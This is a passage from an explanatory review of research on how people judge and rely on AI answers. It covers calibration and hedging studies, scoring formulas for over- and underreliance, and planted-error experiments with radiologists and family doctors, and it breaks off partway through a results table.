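| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With the models' usual explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide, so the explanations left out useful information that was available in the models. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at judging the answers.

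The evidence that people overestimate the models' accuracy is more mixed. The researchers chose questions to cover the full range of the model's probabilities, so they included many that were hard for it. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of the original trivia sample correctly, but only 63% of the selected questions. Participants who expected its normal accuracy would have looked overconfident by 22 percentage points, which is more than their entire calibration error. But the selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions.

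The choice of questions can even lead people to agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Participants who saw no explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the model's wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The paper attributes this result to the difficulty of the questions and describes it as unlikely to generalise. An AUC therefore measures how well people discriminate on a particular set of questions rather than a fixed human ability.

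Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People rated answers with longer explanations as more likely to be right, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version.

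The way the model worded its uncertainty strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest when it wrote "I am not sure", higher for "somewhat sure" and highest for "sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases regardless of whether the answer was right, so people were responding to the wording itself or to the arguments that came with it. The arguments did sometimes change with the wording. For example, when the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a short, unsure explanation of a physics answer, it ended by naming a different answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

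The gains from matched wording are promising but probably overestimated. The researchers simulated a system whose wording consistently matched its probabilities by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match, so no participant actually used such a system. They also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results in the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC across the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the best cut-offs and 0.59 for the usual explanations.

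### When the hedges are in the wrong places

Models' ordinary hedges are still a weak guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were so rare that they separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

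Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether adding hedges to an AI's answers helps people judge whether it is right. They showed 210 people in the UK recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked one. Participants estimated how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece, from 0 to 100, and chose what they would do next. The AI was right about 36% of the time. The table gives the results for the four groups that could not see the board, and leaves out a fifth group that could.

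| What the AI's message contained | Average estimate | Estimate for right picks minus wrong picks | Right picks accepted | Wrong picks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 77.6 | −0.1 | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Added description of the piece | 67.3 | 16.8 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong picks | 56.1 | 27.7 | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, plus hedges where the AI was uncertain | 61.5 | 8.8 | 60.1% | 50.2% |

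People who saw the original text overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 40 points and could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all. Hedges helped when the researchers added them only to wrong answers, but a real system can't do this because it would have to identify which of its answers were wrong.

Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty worked much less well. They also appeared on some right picks, and people's average estimate for those picks fell from 82 to 59. Discrimination was lower than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these hedges didn't help than that they did harm.

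This is consistent with the benefit that Steyvers and colleagues found, because their models' probabilities had an AUC of at least 0.75. In the puzzle exchanges, the AI's stated beliefs did no better than chance, and 69% of the hedged picks were wrong, compared with 64% of all picks. Hedges placed almost at random can make people more doubtful without helping them identify which answers to doubt.

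People may not notice that an AI's stated confidence is misleading. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports an experiment in which only 26% of those who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

People also disagree about what confidence means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the number as the chance that the response was right, and others as the share of the response that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer. Words have a similar problem, since *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to phrases about likelihood.

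The researchers who held the interviews also ran an experiment in which 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot response. Confidence indicators slightly changed people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the response was correct. The effect seems weaker than that of uncertainty expressed in words, possibly because people had no other response to compare theirs with. A small label under a response is also easier to miss than an opening phrase such as "I am not sure".

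### Does asking for a probability make people more careful?

Asking people to rate how likely an AI answer is to be right may make them examine it more closely than they would outside a study, which would change the judgment the rating is meant to measure.

The evidence on this is indirect, as the two findings here concern how people rely on an AI rather than their estimates of whether it is right. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that interfaces that make people think about a decision can reduce overreliance. However, *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that asking people to reflect on their own confidence did not significantly change how they relied on an AI.

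To find out whether asking people for probabilities changes which answers they accept, we would need an experiment in which everyone sees the same answers and decides whether to accept them, but only a randomly chosen half first estimate the probability that each answer is right. If both groups accept the same answers, asking for estimates does not affect these decisions. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Poelitz and colleagues had a group that gave no estimates.

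The objection only slightly weakens the finding that people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the question made participants more careful, ordinary users would presumably do even worse. The objection is more serious for findings about the effects of worded uncertainty. A participant who has to give a number will look for clues, and "I am not sure" is an obvious one. Someone reading quickly for her own purposes might pay it less attention, in which case these experiments overstate how much hedges affect people.

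### Do people act on the probabilities they state?

People can reasonably accept an answer they doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance in which people compare the AI's chance of being right with their own and consider what they stand to gain or lose. A participant who thinks the AI's answer has a 45% chance of being right should still choose it if she thinks her own best guess has a 35% chance.

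After giving their probability estimates, participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the AI was right 39% of the time on those questions. Matched wording improved people's estimates but not their final answers, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted, so their frequent agreement with the AI may not have been blind trust.

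In the puzzle experiment, people's intentions matched their beliefs much more closely. The more their estimates differed between right and wrong picks, the more their acceptance rates did too, and the five groups ranked in the same order on both measures. But participants chose an action alongside their estimate and may have wanted to appear consistent. Their choices also had no effect on the recorded exchange, so the experiment shows only what they said they would do.

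How much people say they trust an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, people who reported more trust followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions when identifying the source of carbohydrates, one part of a task about food. However, their trust ratings did not correlate significantly with reliance in the overall decision. These were general ratings, and a person's estimate of whether a particular answer is right should better predict whether they accept it.

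To test whether people act on their estimates of an AI's accuracy, researchers could ask participants before each decision how likely the AI's answer is to be right and how likely their own is. They could pay participants for correct final answers. If a participant gives the AI's answer 60% and her own 70% but still chooses the AI's, something other than her stated beliefs is influencing her choice, such as the effort of defending her own answer. If such cases are rare, researchers can treat the estimates as a good guide to how people will act.

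## How is reliance on AI advice scored as appropriate or excessive?

Researchers measure reliance by having people make decisions with an AI's help and then scoring those decisions. This shows how people use the AI's answers, whereas probability estimates show what people believe about them. Most studies use the same experimental design, but their scoring formulas differ so much that the same behaviour can count as 20% overreliance under one and 85% under another.

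### The judge-advisor design

The judge-advisor design comes from research on how people take advice from each other. The judge makes the decision and the advisor, here an AI, recommends an answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used the design to study how people detect fake hotel reviews. Each of their 200 participants judged 16 reviews in three steps:

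1. The participant read a review and decided, without help, whether it was genuine or fake.
2. The AI gave its own verdict. Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI.
3. The participant kept or changed her first answer, and earned 12 cents if the final answer was right.

The first answer provides an unaided baseline for that person and that review.

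In the concurrent version of the design, the person sees the case and the advice together and answers once. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, chose this version because many real decisions don't include an independent human answer, and because people may cling to an answer they have already given. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, but it also lets them see who changed their mind.

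### One hundred decisions

Suppose a person and an AI each judge 100 reviews. The table shows how often each is right before the person sees any advice.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right at first | 48 | 12 |
| Person wrong at first | 32 | 8 |

The AI is right 80% of the time and the person 60%. There are only two possible answers, so when the AI and the person disagree, one of them is right. They disagree in 44 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 32 of these.

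Two users start from this position, and neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with. User A switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 32 cases where switching helps and in 9 of the 12 where it hurts. She ends with 75 correct answers (48 + 24 + 3). User B switches in 30 of the 32 and in 3 of the 12, and ends with 87 (48 + 30 + 9).

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It is 89% for both users, because each keeps the 56 answers that already matched and switches in 33 other cases. The switch rate, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, is also the same for both, at 75% (33 out of 44). Neither rate shows that User B makes far better use of the advice.

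Schoeffer and colleagues work out how much can be inferred about the quality of decisions from agreement alone. If the AI is right 80% of the time and someone agrees with it 89% of the time, her final accuracy can be anywhere from 69%, if every AI answer she overrides is right, to 91%, if every one is wrong.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for where a person falls in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. User A scores 0.27 and User B 0.82. They suggest using the score to compare studies of different AI systems, but this is risky because the score can fall when the AI improves, even if the person's judgement stays the same. Among people who agree with the AI more often than it is right, someone who overrides it at random scores 0.2 on average if its accuracy is 80% and 0.1 if it is 90%.

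In a concurrent experiment, researchers don't have participants' first answers, but they can randomly assign some participants to work without the AI. Suppose these participants are right in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, while participants who receive advice and behave like User A are right in 3. The advice has then reduced the second group's correct answers by nine, the same number as User A's harmful switches. Researchers can measure the average effect of the advice this way without asking anyone to answer twice, but they can't tell which people changed their minds or detect changes that cancel out.

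### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way towards the advice. The weight of advice measures how far they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a flat rents for £1,000 a month, the AI says £1,400 and she settles on £1,300. She moved £300 of the £400 towards the AI's figure, so her weight of advice is 0.75. The score would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. It would be negative if she moved away from the advice, and undefined if her first estimate already equalled it.

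Some researchers have used the weight of advice as an objective measure of trust. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) argues that it measures reliance instead.

The weight of advice also doesn't show whether a person moved too far toward the AI's advice, which depends on how large her errors usually are compared with the AI's. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, a person whose errors are typically twice as large as the AI's minimises her average squared error by giving the advice a weight of 0.8. If the AI's errors are twice as large as hers, the best weight is 0.2. A weight of 0.75 is about right in the first case and far too high in the second.

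### Three views of overreliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments from 2020 to 2025 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. They found three competing views of what appropriate reliance means. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. Two took the dominance view, based on whether the AI changed the person's answer and whether the change was for the better.

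The next table applies the three views to Users A and B. It leaves out the two combinations in which someone abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

| First answer | AI | Final answer | User A | User B | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 48 | 48 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | 30 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
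| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 8 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

User A overrelies 17 times under the traditional view and 9 times under the appropriateness view. Under the dominance view, any switch to the AI's answer counts as "overreliance", so she overrelies 33 times, and 24 of those switches are beneficial. This usage is confusing because most researchers use the word to mean a mistake.

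Researchers also have to choose what to divide these counts by. On the traditional view, User A accepts 17 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 85%. On the appropriateness view, User A abandons 9 of the 12 right answers that wrong advice contradicts, a rate of 75%. The appendix to the review defines overreliance as harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements, which gives 9 out of 44, or 20%.

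The last formula is hard to defend. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would score only 27%, because the AI is wrong in 12 of the 44 disagreements. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, so a person who ignored the advice would have an infinite score. Eckhardt and colleagues give the correct formula for weight of advice.

Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. Ten reported how often people correctly switched to the AI's answer, and nine reported how often they correctly refused to switch. Reporting overreliance without underreliance is a serious omission. For example, a warning that frightened User A into ignoring the AI would eliminate her harmful switches but lower her accuracy from 75% to 60%.

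### Correct switches and correct refusals

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting two ratios. They call the first relative AI reliance, and it is the rate of correct switches:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong at first

The second is relative self-reliance, the rate of correct refusals:

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch to the AI's wrong answer ÷ cases where the AI was wrong and the person was right at first

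User A scores 75% (24 out of 32) for correct switches and 25% (3 out of 12) for correct refusals. User B scores 94% and 75%. An ideal user would score 100% on both.

The ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In tasks with more than two options, the person and the AI can also give different wrong answers. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out of both ratios. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested advice from language models, counts switching from one wrong answer to another on a law school admission question as overreliance. The switch doesn't reduce the person's accuracy, but it shows that wrong advice persuaded her.

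In the hotel review experiment, explanations increased correct switches, but the small fall in correct refusals was not statistically significant.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Correct refusals | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| First answers right | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final answers right | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. User B meets this standard, because 87% is higher than 60% and 80%. Participants in the experiment did not, because their final answers weren't significantly more accurate than their first answers.

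Ranking people by two ratios is harder than ranking them by one, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe studies that combine the two sides of reliance into a sum or a ratio. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* divides the rate of correct switches by the rate of harmful ones. User A scores 1 and User B scores 3.75. However, someone who made only 11 of the 32 helpful switches and 1 of the 12 harmful ones would score 4.1, higher than User B, despite ending with only 70 correct answers. Someone who made no harmful switches would have no score, because the formula would divide by zero.

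When reliance is scored by adding up all appropriate decisions, people can raise their total by following the AI more often if it is usually right, without getting any better at judging its advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed right advice did not differ significantly from their effect on how often people followed wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

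### Telling good advice from bad

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish a signal from noise, and separates this ability from their general willingness to say that they have seen one. Here the signal is a disagreement in which the AI is right. A switch is a hit if the AI is right and a false alarm if it is wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

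d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 75% of the curve lies below 0.67, so z(0.75) is 0.67.

User A switches in 75% of disagreements where the AI is right and 75% where it is wrong. Her d′ is 0.67 − 0.67, or 0, so she can't tell good advice from bad. User B has a hit rate of 93.75% and a false alarm rate of 25%, so her d′ is 1.53 − (−0.67), or about 2.2. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, User B's AUC is about 0.94 and User A's is 0.5.

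Suppose User B becomes more cautious but no better or worse at judging advice. Her rate of correct switches might fall from 94% to 82%, while her rate of correct refusals rises from 75% to 90% because she now makes only 10% of the harmful switches. Her d′ stays at 2.2. An intervention that moves these two rates in opposite directions may have changed only people's willingness to switch.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw example-based explanations made more correct switches than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. They also made fewer correct refusals than people who saw no explanation. The confidence intervals are wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the fall), so it isn't clear whether the examples also affected how well people distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

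In the hotel review study, participants who saw no explanations refused most of the wrong advice because they refused most advice of any kind. They switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the disagreements where it was right (hits) and 28.1% of those where it was wrong (false alarms). Their d′, calculated from the group averages, is only about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% rate of correct refusals as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

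With explanations, d′ rises to about 0.23, which is still low. Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than make people switch more often, because correct refusals didn't fall significantly. The lack of a significant fall is weak evidence that there was none, but the accuracy figures support their argument better. The researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong AI verdicts, and participants' initial answers were right slightly more than half the time, so extra switching at random would have lowered their accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points with explanations and fell by 1.6 without them, a significant difference.

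We can also calculate d′ for a concurrent experiment, but it then partly reflects how accurate users are on their own. User A's final answers match 72 of the AI's 80 right answers (90%) and 17 of its 20 wrong ones (85%), which gives a d′ of about 0.25 instead of 0. She appears to discriminate a little because her own first answers are better than chance, even though she can't tell right advice from wrong when it contradicts them.

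A high d′ doesn't show how a person tells good advice from bad either. In a task with two possible answers, when the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right if the person is wrong. User B may therefore know nothing about the AI but recognise when she is guessing. Asking people how confident they are in their first answers would help to separate knowledge of the AI from awareness of their own uncertainty.

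Individual scores also need many cases. Each participant in the hotel review experiment had only about four reviews where they were right and the AI was wrong, and anyone who rejected all the wrong advice would have had an infinite d′. Researchers usually adjust the counts slightly to avoid this. The problem is much worse when the AI rarely makes mistakes.

### When following everything is the best policy

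User C always follows the AI. She gets 80 answers correct, five more than User A, but her overreliance rate is 100% under both the traditional and the appropriateness view because she accepts every wrong answer the AI gives.

User A's scores seem to conflict. Wrong advice misleads her in 75% of the cases where it could, while she rejects right advice in only 25% of the cases where she needs it, which suggests that she relies on the AI too much. But she is less accurate than the AI alone, so she would have done better by accepting all of its advice. This suggests that she relies on it too little.

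Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out this contradiction in published experiments. They trace it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by how the advice turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, had already questioned this standard. Guo and colleagues instead judge people's strategy by whether they chose the source more likely to be right.

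The framework compares people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who can choose only between the person's first answer and the AI's. It uses four quantities:

- The rational baseline is the better of always keeping the first answer and always following the AI. In the example it is 80.
- The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who uses all the available information about each case to decide whom to follow.
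- The mis-reliant benchmark is the best expected score for someone who uses the same information but has to accept the AI's answer as often as the real person did.
- Behavioural performance is what the real person scored.

Reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, and measures how much a person's score falls because they accept advice too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the person's actual score, and measures how much the score falls because they accept advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the rational benchmark and the rational baseline, which is the most that anyone could gain by combining human judgment with AI advice.

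The benchmarks depend on how much the cases reveal about who is right. The table shows how many correct answers per 100 User A loses under three assumptions.

| What the cases reveal | Rational benchmark | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right every time | 92 | 91 | 1 | 16 |
| One useful clue | 87 | 87 | 0 | 12 |
| Nothing | 80 | 75 | 5 | 0 |

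Under the first assumption, a rational person would be right in every case except the eight where both answers are wrong. If she had to switch 33 times, as User A did, she would make all 32 helpful switches and one harmful one. User A's main problem is therefore poor discrimination between helpful and harmful switches.

For the second, suppose the only useful clue is a review's length. When the user and the AI disagree, the AI is right about 30 of the 33 short reviews but only 2 of the 11 long ones. The best policy is to follow the AI on short reviews and ignore it on long ones, which gives 87 correct answers. User B may be doing this. Her three harmful switches would still count as mistakes under all three views in the literature review by Raees and Papangelis, although she could not have avoided them without losing more correct answers elsewhere.

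If the cases contain no clues to when the AI is right, the best policy is always to follow it, because it is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements. User C now relies on it exactly as much as she should, and User A relies on it too little. This assumes that both kinds of mistake matter equally. If a harmful switch does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a missed correction (32 ÷ 12), someone who can't tell when the AI is right should always keep her own answer. The framework can allow for this because it measures losses in payoffs, not just correct answers.

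Telling people to trust the AI less can make them do worse even when their reliance loss is large, which researchers can easily overlook. On the first assumption, User C loses 12 correct answers through excessive reliance and none through poor discrimination, because even someone with perfect information would do no better if they had to accept all the advice. But if User C can't tell good advice from bad and starts rejecting a quarter of it, she will end up like User A and do worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attempts to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

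In a real experiment, researchers don't know exactly how much the cases reveal. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by assuming that the collected data match the true distribution exactly. If every text is unique, the imaginary decision-maker then knows who is right each time, as on the first assumption. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best policy for each group, and test it on held-back data.

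They used the framework to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. In one task, participants answered four-option law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. One group saw no explanations, and the other three each saw a different kind. In all four groups, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations didn't improve their scores. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to rely too much on the AI.

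The reanalysis confirmed that people in all four groups accepted more advice than was ideal. This lowered their performance very little, since the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every group. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. The main analysis used the upper limit, which tends to exaggerate this discrimination loss by assuming that people could have known more than was possible. But poor discrimination was still the main source of loss when Guo and colleagues used the lower limit. Showing these participants which kinds of question the AI got wrong would therefore probably have helped more than telling them how accurate it was on average.

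The framework can also show that an experiment had little chance of success. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, also on fake hotel reviews, the AI was consistently better than the participants. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score, so even participants who made the best use of the AI's advice could hardly have outperformed it. Researchers can check for this with a small pilot study before they recruit hundreds of participants to test an explanation or a warning.

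### Which score to use

The best score depends on what researchers want to know. The table matches questions to scores and gives the results for the three users.

| Question | Score | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do people end up with the AI's answer? | Agreement rate | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| How often does the AI change an answer it disagrees with? | Switch rate | 75% | 75% | 100% |
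| How often do the AI's errors end up in final decisions? | Share of wrong advice accepted | 85% | 55% | 100% |
| How often does the AI talk people out of a right answer? | 100% minus correct refusals | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| How often does the AI correct people's mistakes? | Correct switches | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| Can people tell good advice from bad? | d′ | 0 | 2.2 | None |
| Do people with the AI beat both the AI and people alone? | Final accuracy, compared with 80% and 60% | No (75%) | Yes (87%) | No (80%) |

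User C never refuses advice, so she has no meaningful d′, and her choices don't show whether she could have told good advice from bad. For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice instead of the switch rate. They need Guo and colleagues' two losses to find out whether people would gain more from changing how much they rely on the AI or from judging its advice better.

A hospital that wants to know how many of an AI's mistakes will reach patients should measure the share of wrong advice that doctors accept, including cases where they would have made the same mistake alone. A researcher who wants to know whether the AI misleads doctors should leave those cases out. Both might call their result the overreliance rate, so they need to report the formula. It would be better still to publish the number of cases for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that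 readers could calculate every score in the table.

These scores work best when each piece of advice is simply right or wrong and people either accept or reject it. Raees and Papangelis note that this often isn't true of generative AI. A chatbot's reply may contain nine correct statements and one false one, and a user may copy half of it and rewrite the rest. Researchers can score each factual statement separately, but they first have to decide whether a false date counts as much as a false diagnosis.

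## What do people do when the AI's advice is deliberately wrong?

Researchers can observe overreliance only when the AI is wrong. If they wait for a system to make its own mistakes, they may collect very few. The system will also often fail on cases that people find hard, which makes it difficult to tell whether its advice misled anyone. Many researchers therefore write the wrong answers themselves, so that they can choose which cases the advice gets wrong and show other participants correct advice on the same cases.

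Much of this research tests doctors. They usually do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, especially if they are inexperienced. Several of the experiments have no group that works without advice, which makes it harder to tell how much worse doctors do with wrong advice than with none.

### Three conditions on the same cases

In a complete planted-error experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive no AI advice, correct advice or wrong advice, and everyone judges the same cases. Suppose people make mistakes in 30% of cases without AI, 10% with correct advice and 70% with wrong advice. The wrong advice then accounts for 40 of the 70 percentage points, because people would have made mistakes in 30% of cases without it.

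If the researchers leave out the no-AI condition, they see only the 60-point gap between correct and wrong advice, which could come from two very different situations.

| | Errors with correct AI | Errors with no AI | Errors with wrong AI | Benefit of correct advice | Harm of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | 10% | 30% | 70% | 20 points | 40 points |
| Harder cases | 10% | 65% | 70% | 55 points | 5 points |

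On the harder cases, people were mostly wrong before they saw the AI's advice, so there were few right answers for wrong advice to change. An experiment with only two conditions can't distinguish these situations. But as long as correct advice doesn't make people less accurate, the harm from wrong advice can't be larger than the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

The third condition also helps show whether people are better off with the AI overall. They make fewer mistakes with it on the easier cases if it is wrong less than a third of the time, and on the harder cases if it is wrong less than about 92% of the time. Both figures assume that people respond to advice the same way however often it is wrong, which is doubtful when errors are very rare.

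If a case has more than two possible answers, counting all mistakes together can hide part of the advice's influence. The next table divides the answers on the easier cases by whether they match the AI's mistake.

| Answer | No AI | Wrong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70% | 30% |
| The wrong answer that the AI recommends | 5% | 60% |
| Another wrong answer | 25% | 10% |

Wrong advice changes 55% of answers to the AI's mistake but lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. The 15-point difference comes from people who would have been wrong anyway but gave the AI's wrong answer instead of a different one.

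### How often people make the AI's mistake unprompted

People who haven't seen an AI's advice can still make the same mistake as the AI surprisingly often. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In randomly selected consultations, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed likely diagnoses. In the rest, it produced diagnoses that the doctor couldn't see.

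When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestions 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see them and 38.8% of the time if they were hidden. Because doctors often matched the suggestions without seeing them, the best estimate of the advice's effect is the difference of 17 percentage points, and even that could be due to chance (the odds ratio was 2.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 5.19).

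The overlap was probably large because the researchers chose difficult cases and because the assistant's only information came from the consultation. If a doctor never asked about an important symptom, neither the doctor nor the assistant could take it into account.

The assistant made these mistakes on its own. It also suggested questions for the doctor to ask, so doctors who could see it may have steered their consultations differently, and the cases it got wrong may have differed between the two conditions. A researcher who decides in advance which advice will be wrong can compare the same errors in both conditions.

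The assistant seems to have been useful overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, although they had no reference books or search engine in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

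*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists would follow wrong suggestions about breast X-rays. Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer.

Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of what they were told was an AI system. The AI was simulated, so the researchers controlled what it suggested. It gave the correct category for the first 10 mammograms and the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

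| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so researchers who tested only correct suggestions might have concluded that experience hardly mattered.

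The wrong suggestions clearly influenced the radiologists, but the gaps in accuracy don't show how much harm they did. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists' performance without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. If the inexperienced group would have rated half of the mammograms correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points and correct ones raised it by about 30. If they would have rated 75% correctly alone, wrong suggestions caused nearly all of the gap. Each radiologist also saw correct and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so some of the gap could reflect differences in difficulty unless the researchers swapped the correct and wrong suggestions between readers.

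Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. They averaged 4.0 on the paper's measure of bias for these errors, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones. In a clinic, ratings that are too high can lead to unnecessary biopsies.

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when the AI's output is wrong, so their experiment doesn't show that AI makes breast screening worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence on AI and diagnosis, including a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women that measured the combined effect of a real system's correct and incorrect output. In that trial, AI support increased the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% with and without it.

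### Trainees who see both versions of a case

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, dealt with differences in difficulty by making two versions of every case. They used a language model to write 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. One version of each report came with a reasonable AI estimate of cancer risk, and the other with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training as specialists) each saw one version of each report. The researchers balanced the versions so that, for every report, some residents saw the reasonable estimate and others saw the wrong one.

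The residents chose a BI-RADS category and decided what should happen next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

| Residents | Decision | Correct AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Category | 57.3% right | 38.7% right |
| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% right | 45.3% right |
| Advanced | Category | 88.0% right | 85.3% right |
| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% right | 89.3% right |

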